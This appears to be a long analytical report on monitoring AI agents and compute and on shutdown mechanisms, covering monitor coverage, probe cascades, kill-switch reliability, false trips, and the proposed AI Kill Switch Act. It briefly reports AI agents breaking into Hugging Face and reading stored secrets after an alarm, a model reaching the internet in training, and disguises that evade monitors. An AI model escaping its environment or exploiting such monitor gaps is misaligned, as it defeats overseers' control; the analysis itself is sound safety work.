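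Anthropic has had testers attack its monitoring as well. It published Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the model Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April and amended it three days later to make clear that the testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the full system. The difference can be large. Suppose that a component catches 90% of violations in the sessions it reads, that it reads 80% of sessions, and that reviewers uphold 90% of true alarms. The company would then confirm only 65% of violations, even though its test result was 90%. (These figures are invented.)

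Coverage is also a weakness at OpenAI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found several flaws in the company's monitoring and estimated that only about 75 to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*.

Anthropic also had a monitor fail silently from May 2025 to April 2026, when a filter meant to catch dangerous biological requests was not working on the system its contractors used to talk to its models. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody could have found the missing alarms in the logs. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic later had a newer model scan everything people had typed during that period, and the model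 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. After also setting aside other deliberate testing, Anthropic checked the remaining 62 conversations by hand and found none that gave an attacker useful help, so the harm seems to have been small. A working filter would presumably have logged many of the 757 internal transcripts, which means Anthropic was regularly sending its monitor test cases without checking whether they raised any alarms.

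### The computing cost of monitoring

Reading every session with a capable model takes a lot of computation. A monitor as large as the agent it watches has to process about as many tokens as the agent did, so one reading takes roughly as much arithmetic as the original work, plus whatever the monitor needs to write its own reasoning. But the monitor reads the session as a prompt, and processing a prompt uses chips more efficiently than generating text does. OpenAI's March system used GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its strongest model for the purpose, at the highest reasoning setting.

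Neither company has published what share of its computing power goes to monitoring. thezvi quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as telling the journalist Alex Heath that the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring systems.

OpenAI now saves computing power by checking sessions in stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four. The first uses activation probes, small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in the numbers inside the model as it runs. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible and accepts many false alarms. A language model then reads the sessions the probes flag, and an investigating agent examines any that still look suspicious. For sensitive work, a further automated check compares the session with network logs before anyone is paged.

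Suppose that a probe uses 1 unit of compute per session, the language model uses 100 to read a session, and the probes flag 10% of sessions (again, invented figures). OpenAI also sends the model a random 5% of the sessions that the probes do not flag, so the model reads 14.5% of all sessions. The average is then 15.5 units per session, compared with 100 if the model read every session.

The random 5% makes up almost a third of the reading in this example, but it is one of the few ways to find out what the probes miss. If the later layers found three violations in it, the full set of unflagged sessions would contain about 60. This estimate excludes violations that the later layers also miss. Each violation that gets past the probes has only a one in 20 chance of being read, so the sample is much more useful for measuring misses than for preventing them.

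The savings don't apply to internal Codex traffic or the most advanced models' reinforcement learning runs, which skip the probes and go straight to the language model, according to NDTV Profit. Monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those built on the related models Terra and Luna, although OpenAI attributes part of the gap to instructions it had tuned for Sol.

Monitoring also takes time. OpenAI's monitors work asynchronously, so an agent carries on while they read what it has already done, and training doesn't have to wait for each investigation. OpenAI is moving towards checking its most sensitive traffic at least every 30 minutes. An agent that misbehaved just after one check could run for 30 minutes before the next, up to 15 more before the alarm typically reached a person, and another 30 before the rule required a pause. The total of 75 minutes is much less than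 the five and a half hours of 19 July, but it is long enough for an agent to finish what it was doing. OpenAI warns developers that an action may be complete before the monitor identifies a problem, and that stopping the agent does not undo it.

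## Wrongful shutdowns and shutdowns that fail

The equipment that stops the machines after reviewers uphold an alarm can make two kinds of error. It can stop machines that should have kept running (a false trip), or leave them running after someone orders a necessary stop (a failure on demand). Oil platforms, chemical plants and railways have used automatic shutdown systems for decades, and their engineers measure both errors. No such figures seem to have been published for AI compute.

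### A switch that sits unused

A shutdown valve may go years without anybody needing it. If it seizes up, nothing happens, so the fault stays hidden until the next test or the next emergency. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of engineering lecture slides, derive the average probability of failure on demand (PFD) from this. Suppose that hidden faults appear at a constant rate of λ per year, and that a test every T years finds and repairs them all. Just after a test, the probability that the valve has failed is zero. It climbs to about λT just before the next test, so the average is about

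PFD ≈ λT / 2

With λ = 0.01 (one hidden fault per century) and a test every year, one stop order in 200 (0.5%) would fail. Monthly tests would cut this to 0.04%. If nobody ever tested the valve, the probability of failure would keep rising and reach about 5% after five years.

The obvious improvement is a second switch, arranged so that either one can stop the machines. If their faults are independent, the formula becomes (λT)²/3, which gives one failure in 30,000. (The divisor is three instead of four because both switches are most likely to have failed at the same time, late in the interval.)

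Real switches also fail together when they share a firmware bug or an expired certificate. Engineers often assume that a fixed fraction of faults, β, disables every switch at once. This adds βλT/2 to the total, however many switches there are.

| Switches, any one of which is enough | PFD if all faults are independent | PFD if 10% of faults are shared |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Two | 0.003% | 0.053% |
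| Three | 0.00003% | 0.050% |

When switches can fail from shared faults, adding a second makes the system about nine times as reliable, rather than the 150 times it would be without shared faults, and adding a third makes almost no further difference. A single switch tested monthly is more reliable than three tested yearly. Lundteigen and Rausand give an example with a similar fault rate and three channels, two of which must work. In that example, shared causes account for about 87% of the failure probability.

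Shared causes of failure could matter even more for AI chips, since thousands of identical chips run identical firmware. A single firmware bug could leave all 10,000 chips in a cluster running after an order to stop. If each chip instead had an independent 0.5% chance of failing to stop, about 50 would keep running, which is far too few to continue a large training run but might be enough to keep a finished model answering requests.

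In *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2010) warn that careless use of these formulas can produce extremely good but unrealistic figures, and that the results should be used to compare designs, not treated as true values. Nobody knows the failure rate, λ, for a switch on an AI chip. The formulas also cover only accidental faults, so they can't predict how often an operator or an AI agent would disable the switch on purpose.

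Hauge and colleagues also stress that engineers should assess the whole path from sensor to switch. If a monitor misses 10% of violations and the switch fails in 0.5% of cases, about 10.5% of violations continue. A perfect switch would lower that figure by only about half a percentage point.

### How often innocent faults stop a training run

Engineers count false trips per year because they happen without anyone ordering a shutdown. The harms include lost production, stress on equipment and hazards during the restart, according to *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry* (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2008). Adding a second switch that can stop the plant on its own makes false trips more frequent. If each switch trips falsely once in ten years, the plant stops about once in five years.

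The same multiplication has a much larger effect on a cluster. If each chip had its own switch that tripped falsely once a century, a run on 16,384 chips would suffer about 164 false trips a year, or one every 2.2 days. Because the chips work in lockstep, each trip could interrupt the whole run.

False trips at that rate would still be rare compared with ordinary breakdowns. In 2024 Meta published a record of 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100s. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, and attributed roughly 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The hypothetical false trips would have increased the total number of interruptions by about 6%.

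Going by Meta's record, a verifier that treated every unexplained interruption as possible tampering would have received nearly eight alarms a day from one compliant run. Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. The system regularly saved its progress in files called checkpoints, and software handled most restarts. If a false trip ends quickly, such an operator therefore loses little more than the work done since the last checkpoint.

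### Voting among three detectors

A verifier can reduce false trips by requiring several detectors to agree before anything stops. Take three independent detectors, each of which misses 10% of violations and falsely flags 1% of compliant cases. If any one of them can trigger a stop, a violation escapes only when all three miss it:

0.1³ = 0.001, or 0.1%

A compliant case goes free only when all three leave it alone, so the false-positive rate is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. If two of the three must agree, a violation escapes when at least two detectors miss it:

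3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%

The same formula with 0.01 in place of 0.1 gives a false-positive rate of about 0.03%. The last two columns of the table show the results of applying each rule once to the earlier example of 10,000 clusters, 10 of them in violation.

| Detectors that must agree | Violations missed | Compliant cases flagged | Violators caught, out of 10 | Compliant clusters stopped, out of 9,990 |
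|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.1% | 3% | 9.99 | 297 |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 0.03% | 9.7 | 3 |
| All three | 27% | One in a million | 7.3 | 0.01 |

Requiring two out of three detectors to agree before a shutdown appears to reduce both false alarms and missed detections compared with a single detector, but this calculation depends entirely on the detectors' errors being independent.

Suppose that one compliant case in 1,000 is a scientific program that triggers all three detectors, and that each detector's overall false-positive rate is still 1%. The false-positive rate for unanimous agreement rises from one in a million to one in 1,000, and the rate for two out of three rises from 0.03% to 0.12%. Similarly, if half of each detector's misses come from a disguise that evades all three, the any-one rule misses 5% of violations instead of 0.1%.

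Chip counters, current probes and facility meters all respond to the pattern of computation in training, so they probably make many of the same errors. Job records or a whistleblower's account would be more useful as a second check, because their errors have different causes.

Running the same monitor again is a poor substitute for using a different one, because a monitor can repeat its errors. According to Axios, Anthropic ran a monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks by AI agents. The monitor caught eight attacks every time, so an average run caught at least 20%. If every run had an independent 20% chance of catching each attack, only about four of the 40 would have escaped all ten runs. In the test, half of the attacks did.

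The rules for voting also apply to the people who authorise a shutdown. Requiring several parties to approve any enforcement, as Baker and colleagues suggest, makes a wrongful shutdown less likely, but one absent party can then block a necessary one. If each of three parties is independently unreachable 5% of the time, an order that needs all three fails 14% of the time, while an order that needs any two fails 0.7% of the time.

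### What a chip should do when it loses the signal

Designers also have to decide what a chip does when it receives no signal. Most industrial shutdown systems stop the process when certain components fail or the power goes out, according to *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems*. This makes them less likely to fail when a shutdown is needed, but it also makes them prone to false trips.

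The Center for a New American Security proposed licensed chips that would also stop by default. The alternative is a chip that keeps running until it receives an authenticated order to stop.

| | Stops when the licence or signal is lost | Runs until it receives a stop order |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody cuts the network cable | Stops | Keeps running, and no order can reach it |
| The licence server breaks down | Compliant chips stop | Compliant chips keep running |
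| The server sends wrong answers | Compliant chips may stop | Compliant chips may stop |
| Likelier error | False trip | Failure on demand |

A treaty verifier can't rely on the second design, because an operator that wants to break the rules can cut the cable. A company that wants to be able to stop its own agents has less reason to fear this, and may prefer the second design to avoid the false trips.

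The length of the licence determines how severe the trade-off is. If each chip renews a 30-day licence only when it runs out, and renewals are spread evenly through the month, a one-day server failure stops about 3% of chips. That is enough to prevent a lockstep run from continuing normally. If the chips instead renew on day 15, they can all survive a failure of up to 15 days. However, once the verifier starts refusing renewals, a chip keeps running for another 15 to 30 days.

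A long licence can expire soon enough to interrupt a typical training run of 100 days, but too late to stop an agent that is breaking into another company's servers. A verifier could combine the licence with a stop order that takes effect at once. The order would handle urgent cases, and the licence would eventually expire on any chip that the order didn't reach.

Licences also shouldn't depend directly on a check that often fails for innocent reasons. If one slow reply in a location check cancelled a licence, a broken network cable could shut down a data centre.

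### Two outages caused by the safeguards

The third row of the table describes a failure at Microsoft in August 2007. Microsoft's servers checked whether copies of Windows were genuine, and the company had designed the system to accept every copy if those servers were unavailable. On 24 August, staff accidentally put unfinished software on the servers, which then rejected valid copies. Because the servers were still online, the system did not switch to accepting every copy.

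Microsoft reversed the change within half an hour. This repaired the servers that activated new copies, but the ones that validated existing copies kept returning wrong results until the next day, about 19 hours after the trouble began. By Microsoft's count, the error affected fewer than 12,000 computers, and those with Windows Vista lost some features instead of shutting down. The mild penalty limited the harm, since a rule for lost signals doesn't protect anyone from a signal that arrives but is wrong.

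The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024 was far larger. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can crash the computer. At 04:09 UTC it sent out new detection data that referred to 21 input values, but the program supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing value, it accessed invalid memory and Windows crashed. A bug in CrowdStrike's checking tool had let the faulty data through.

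CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, according to Microsoft. Many of them crashed again whenever they restarted, before they could download a repair, and technicians had to go to many of the machines and delete the faulty file by hand. Airlines, hospitals and banks were among the customers.

CrowdStrike had sent the data to all its customers at once, and afterwards promised to release such updates in stages. An organisation that maintained shutdown firmware for AI chips could also stage its updates, starting with 1% of the chips. It would have to choose whole clusters, though, because a bad update to 1% of the chips in every cluster could halt every large run.

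### Three false nuclear alarms

Nuclear warning systems provide better-known cases of a false alarm that could have set off an irreversible response.

| Date | False signal | Cause | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | American displays showed a large Soviet missile attack | A simulated attack entered the live warning system | Officers checked with radar and satellite stations, which had detected no launch |
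| 3 June 1980 | American displays showed changing numbers of incoming missiles | A computer chip failed in communications equipment | The numbers made no sense, and the sensors had detected nothing |
| 26 September 1983 | Soviet satellites reported five American missile launches | Sunlight reflected off high clouds | The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm |

In 1979, fighter aircraft took off before officers ended the response, as did the president's emergency command plane, without the president. In 1980, bomber crews started their engines before officers ended the response. These steps were reversible, so officers had time to compare the displays with the raw sensor data, which showed no attack.

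Petrov had less evidence. He doubted that the United States would begin a war with only five missiles, and he distrusted the new satellite system. Ground radar could not have confirmed an attack until the missiles came over the horizon.

Both American alarms also began with something meant for testing or training. In 1980, the communications equipment constantly sent messages to check that the line was working. These messages had the same form as an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the broken chip replaced some zeros with twos. Positive controls carry a similar risk, because one that looks exactly like a real violation could trigger a real shutdown. The verifier could disconnect the switch during the test, but then the test wouldn't reveal a broken switch.

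### Throttle, isolate, pause, shut down

A wrongful stop does less harm if the verifier begins with a measure that it can reverse.

| Measure | What happens | Cost to a compliant operator | What it may fail to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle | The chips run more slowly | Delay | Harm that needs little computation |
| Isolate | The chips keep working without outside connections or credentials | Users lose service | The training itself |
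| Pause | Work stops after the system saves its state | Delay and a restart | Copies running elsewhere |
| Shut down | Work stops and the machines may lose power | Unsaved work and a longer restart | Copies running elsewhere |

Throttling suits slow violations. If a verifier cuts a suspicious 100-day training run to a tenth of its speed for a week, the run advances by only 0.7 days while inspectors investigate. If the alarm was false, the operator has lost 6.3 days of progress, slightly less than the 7 days lost in a full pause. But an agent that is about to use a stolen password may still succeed at a tenth of its normal speed.

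Isolation works better in that case. It can also help with undeclared training, since an operator can't copy the finished weights to another site over a network that has been cut. The run continues, but the verifier has more time to decide whether to destroy anything.

How reversible a shutdown is depends on how well the restart goes. Railway's customers waited hours for service to return after Google restored the company's account. An operator that wants to limit the harm from false trips therefore has to rehearse restarts as well as shutdowns. Deleting model weights is the hardest measure to justify early, because the weights can't be restored after a successful appeal unless someone kept a copy.

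Under the break-even formula, a gentler measure is justified at a lower probability of violation, and the operator can appeal while it is in force. The appeal helps a compliant operator only if someone has specified what evidence would end the measure and by when.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The US government has already caused the shutdown of one large AI system, using export-control powers. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic received an order to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including its own foreign staff. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off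 everybody, including American users whom the order allowed to keep access.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic found in tests that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. It argued that such a narrow bypass should not lead to the recall of a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

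If Anthropic is right, this was a false trip, but the company had an interest in saying so and the government didn't concede it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he was lifting the restrictions after Anthropic had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks", according to a Financial Times report cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

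On 26 June the government let some American organisations, reportedly around 100, use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding, so the episode continued to affect users after the shutdown ended.

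Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe models, as long as a statute sets out a fair and transparent process. Six weeks after the order, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would create an emergency power with some of those features.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It applies only if the company also offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, that would exclude a new model in its first year, although the Secretary of Homeland Security could change the definitions by rule.

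The secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- the AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- its unintended conduct causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

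The last item is broad enough to cover an agent that ignores an instruction in order to finish a task and harms no one. The bill requires the secretary to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence first, but it sets no standard of proof. Much of the protection against a wrongful shutdown therefore comes from the requirement that the response be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

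The possible measures range from stopping inference or suspending one account to a complete shutdown. When writing the rules, the secretary would have to consider graded steps, such as throttling, disabling one capability, or moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. The secretary would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. The company would carry out the order itself, since the bill gives officials no direct access to its servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

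A company could petition for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force. The secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days from receiving the order to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review it. Had the same timetable applied to Fable 5, a prompt petition would have produced an answer, possibly a refusal, by about 17 June, two weeks before users got the model back. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no procedure for restarting a system.

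It does more to prevent failures on demand. Companies would have to maintain the ability to stop their systems, confirm that they had obeyed an order, and preserve the model's weights and operating records. Officials would then verify the stop through an audit, operating data or an inspection. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

But the text does not require regular tests of the switch. The audit comes after a shutdown order, too late to prevent the damage from a hidden fault. Homeland Security could add tests when it writes the rules, and probably should, because under the λT/2 formula a switch that is tested less often is more likely to fail when it is needed.

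It is also unclear whether the bill covers the incident that prompted it. OpenAI's agents, using an unreleased model, broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and applies to systems offered to third parties. A lawyer might argue that the test ended when the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. However, the bill doesn't define the other kinds of structured testing.

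Speed is another problem. Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident, but the break-in at Hugging Face lasted only three days. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. He also fears misuse, and expects companies to aim for the legal minimum instead of competing on safety. The reporting deadline supports his doubt about speed, but it has little bearing on the duty to keep a working switch, because a company could use the switch without waiting for the government.

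The bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026. Its Democratic sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants Congress to pass it before the current term ends on 3 January. If it doesn't pass by then, somebody will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Lieu will be in the House Democratic leadership. The Republican Brett Guthrie has also backed a required kill switch, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*.

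### Automatic shutdown or human confirmation

Technology leaders disagree about how much to rely on human-operated shutdown switches. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has endorsed them for emergencies, while Bill Gates called a kill switch "not enough" and urged continuous automated monitoring, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026). These positions are compatible, since software can monitor a system while a person decides whether to shut it down. It is harder to settle whether the software may act before the person has decided.

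The main argument for letting a monitoring system shut down AI compute automatically is speed. OpenAI's agents were still reading stored secrets after the alarm of 19 July, and the company's 30-minute rule would shorten such delays but not eliminate them. Axios reports that OpenAI wants fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe problems.

Software carries out a mistaken shutdown as quickly as a correct one. If only 3% of alarms are true and every alarm triggers a shutdown, 97% of shutdowns will be wrong. A faulty CrowdStrike update disabled millions of computers in little more than an hour. An attacker who learned how to cause false alarms could also use automatic shutdown against a competitor.

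The importance of this speed depends on the violation. An undeclared training run lasts for weeks, so the verifier usually loses little by spending a day checking the evidence, but a break-in can be over in minutes. It would therefore make sense to give software more authority over an agent's network access than over a data centre's power supply.

The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, which machines produced and people recognised, are weaker evidence for human confirmation than they seem. No attack was under way in any of these cases, so an officer who dismissed every alarm would have been right each time. Petrov's reasoning would have failed against a small attack. Human confirmation helps only if the reviewer has other evidence to consult, as the American officers did. Otherwise the reviewer may repeat the software's mistake, as apparently happened with Belo's accounts.

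Software could instead pause the work automatically and leave any further step to a person. In the example of 10,000 clusters, the monitor raises about 306 false alarms a day. If every alarm caused a pause and reviewers cleared each false one within two hours, compliant operators would lose 612 of their roughly 240,000 cluster-hours a day, or about 0.26%. If each false alarm instead caused a shutdown that took a day to reverse, they would lose about 3%.

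The low figure depends on having enough reviewers, and it counts all lost hours equally. A training run can resume from a checkpoint two hours later with little harm, but a hospital that uses a model to answer urgent questions can't wait that long. It would need a backup that was already running when the pause began.

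## How much testing would justify relying on a monitor

Before relying on a monitor, a verifier needs to measure its detection rate, its false-alarm rate and how often an alarm that calls for a stop leads to one. Each figure holds only under certain conditions, and a small test leaves a wide margin of error, so a useful claim states the conditions and the confidence level. In an invented example, a monitor on servers of one named type running four declared workloads catches at least 90% of undeclared training runs longer than an hour and raises at most one false alarm per site per week. An ordered pause takes effect within ten minutes at least 90% of the time. All three figures hold with 95% confidence. Nobody seems to have published a claim this complete for a monitor of AI compute.

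### Trials without a mistake

If a monitor catches each violation with probability d, independently of the others, it catches all of n violations with probability dⁿ. For d = 0.9 and n = 29, that is 4.7%. A monitor that catches 90% of violations or fewer would therefore get through 29 trials without a miss less than one time in 20. If a monitor does get through them, the verifier can claim with 95% confidence that it catches more than 90%. For a confidence C, the number of trials without a miss is

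n = ln(1 − C) / ln d

rounded up.

| Detection rate to show | Trials at 95% confidence | Trials at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 44 |
| 99% | 299 | 459 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

According to Ladkin and Littlewood's *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (2015), safety software must handle about 300 demands without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 100 demands. For 99% confidence, it must handle about 460.

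A test that allows no misses will also reject many good monitors. A monitor that catches 95% of violations has only a 23% chance of getting through 29 trials without a miss. The verifier can allow one miss and run 46 trials instead, but has to choose that rule before seeing the results.

There are too few of the largest training runs to test a monitor on thoroughly. Epoch AI projects about 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027. If a verifier had monitored the training of all 30 and caught every one, it could still claim a detection rate of only just over 90%. Evidence for a higher rate would have to come from smaller runs or simulations.

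False alarms follow a similar rule. If they occur at random at a rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in E hours is e^(−rE), which falls to 5% when rE is about 3. After E hours without a false alarm, the verifier can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/E per hour. Kimpson recorded no false alarms in 0.475 hours of text generation, which is consistent with a rate of up to 6.3 an hour, or about 150 a day from one card. The single false alarm in 8.35 idle hours is consistent with a rate of up to 0.6 an hour.

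To show that a monitor raises fewer than one false alarm a year across 10,000 machines, a verifier needs about 30,000 machine-years of testing without a false alarm, or three years on all 10,000. A single false alarm in that time raises the requirement to about 47,000 machine-years. A monitor that only just met the target would have a 5% chance of passing. Testing for fewer than one false alarm a day takes about 30,000 machine-days, or three days on all 10,000 machines. That rate is acceptable if reviewers handle the alarms, but not if each one triggers an automatic shutdown.

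The response needs trials too. When a model reached the internet during training in September, OpenAI's monitors, reviewers and pause all worked. But one success in one trial shows, with 95% confidence, only that the response works at least 5% of the time. A verifier could run 29 drills, planting a violation in each and checking whether the machines stop. If they stopped every time, it could claim with the same confidence that the whole sequence works more than 90% of the time. Separate tests showing that the monitor and the switch each work 90% of the time would support only 81% for the two together.

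### Why the real uncertainty is larger

These formulas assume independent trials. Kimpson's 188 detected episodes would support a detection rate of at least 98.4% if they were independent, but all came from seven runs on one day. If detections within a run tend to succeed or fail together, the evidence is closer to seven successes in seven trials, which supports a minimum of only 65%. The minimum the evidence supports is probably between those figures. False alarms can cluster too, so Kimpson calls the limit of 6.3 an hour approximate.

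The same question arises with hardware. Rahman and Tajdari's detector worked on each of nine GPU models when they left that model out of the fitting data. This is strong evidence about those nine models, but nine successes in nine trials only support a success rate of at least 72% on the next model to come out. Even that figure assumes that future chips are random draws from the same population.

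Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the inputs in future use must have exactly the same distribution as the inputs in the test. In their example, some critical software has a maintenance mode, which a particular combination of inputs switches on. The supplier's operating records contain no examples of that mode because nobody thought them relevant. If the combination occasionally occurs in a new installation, the software fails there, however long its record of success. A monitor in a compliant data centre could likewise encounter inputs that were missing from its test, such as those from a diagnostic program that technicians run once a quarter.

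In another of their examples, a developer assured assessors that some software didn't depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working. More hours of ordinary testing would not have exposed the dependence.

Simulation can supply any number of trials. Kimpson and colleagues simulated 2,000 compliant days, more than five years of operation at one site. Their interval for the false-alarm rate, 0.05 to 0.44% per day, reflects only sampling error within the simulation. The error from differences between the simulator and a real data centre could be much larger. Some of the figures are also imprecise within the simulation. They set the tracker's 1% threshold for five-minute windows from 200 traces, of which only about two exceeded it, so the true rate could be as high as 3%.

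Calibrating on real data is slower, because recording the 5,000 compliant windows that the day-long test uses as a reference would take 17 days at one site. The verifier would also have to be sure that nobody trained a large model there during that time.

Ladkin and Littlewood also require that testers notice every failure. This is easy in a laboratory, where the researcher knows which recordings contain training. Over a year of ordinary operation, the verifier can measure false alarms once reviewers have investigated each alarm, but will learn little about misses without using positive controls.

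Any change to the system weakens the earlier evidence. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that repairing a fault can introduce a worse one, and that confidence in a repair seems to require another long period without failures. A verifier that adjusts the threshold after every false alarm may never complete the three years in the example. Even if the threshold stayed the same, operators would probably replace some of the chips in that time.

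Repairs also bring smaller gains over time. In test data from a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the expected time to the next failure rose from 289 units after 40 failures to 1,054 after 130. Total running time rose almost 12-fold over the same period, while this expected time rose less than fourfold. The common faults had appeared early, leaving the rare ones. A monitor's false alarms could follow the same pattern, with the verifier dealing first with everyday causes and then with a long series of unusual ones.

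The most serious problem for a treaty is that a cheating operator doesn't choose a disguise at random. Suppose there are 20 disguises, and a monitor always catches 19 of them but never catches the last. Testing with randomly chosen disguises would give a detection rate of 95%, but an operator who found the last disguise would escape every time. The facility-meter tracker worked against nearly every simulated disguise but missed most windows under the strongest one, and a determined violator would use that one or something better.

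No sample-size formula covers disguises that nobody has thought of. A verifier can instead pay skilled people to search for them, then publish how much time and access the searchers had. A failed search by ten people over six months is better evidence that the monitor is hard to fool than a failed search by two people over a week, but it can't be converted into an error rate.

### What testing alone cannot establish

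In the early 1990s, engineers debated how much testing would justify relying on aircraft software. Regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure.

Littlewood and Strigini asked what a failure-free test says about the future. For an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, they showed that after t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of a further t hours without one is

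t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. The observer would have to watch a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of a billion more. Someone who tests for 1,000 hours and concludes that the system will probably run for a million without failing must have believed this almost as strongly before the test.

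They then considered where such a belief could come from. A good record with earlier products gives only limited support. If a method has succeeded all n times it was used, an observer with no prior opinion should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 86% after five successes. Mathematical proofs apply to a description of the system, which may not match the system in use. Separately written versions of a program tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, much as monitors that respond to the same physical signal would. Combining all this evidence increases the confidence that is justified, but not by the several orders of magnitude needed to meet the aircraft requirement.

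Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion by calculating how long testing would take. If a system fails once in a billion ten-hour missions, testers running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years on average for the first failure. They added that costs rarely allow more than ten copies.

A monitor's detection rate can be tested in a practical number of trials, such as 29 or 299, and is well outside the range that Butler and Finelli call ultrareliable. The false-alarm rate can fall within that range. One false alarm a year across 10,000 machines is about one in 88 million machine-hours. Data centres have an advantage over aircraft makers because they run thousands of copies of the same hardware, so machine-hours add up quickly. But those copies also share software, cooling and workloads, so a thousand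 machines watched for a day could all produce no false alarms for the same reason.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that seldom have to act and that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time before a failure drops to 16 days, even at the aircraft level of reliability. A monitor's scoring software can benefit from this exception because it can process stored recordings much faster than real time. A shutdown switch is also seldom needed, but each drill stops real machines. If a cluster loses two hours of work in each drill, it loses about 25 days over 299 drills.

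In one of several replies, *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He adds that where they can, engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

Another reply is to design systems that are easier to assess. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes backing up a complex channel with one so simple that it may contain no design faults. Any engineer can then use simple arithmetic to calculate what reliability an assessor may claim. If the complex channel fails on 1% of demands and there is a 1% chance that the simple one is faulty, the chance that both fail is at most 0.01% under the model. For AI chips, a licence timer in hardware might be simple enough to serve as the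 backup, but a detector made of hundreds of decision trees would not.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier work and described two opposite reactions to it. Some engineers rejected the use of probabilities for design faults. Others concluded that, since nobody could demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, regulators were right to certify software by its development process instead. Littlewood and Strigini rejected both views. They denied having set a fixed limit on what tests can show, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but doubts about the test equipment then mattered more than the number of trials.

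*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

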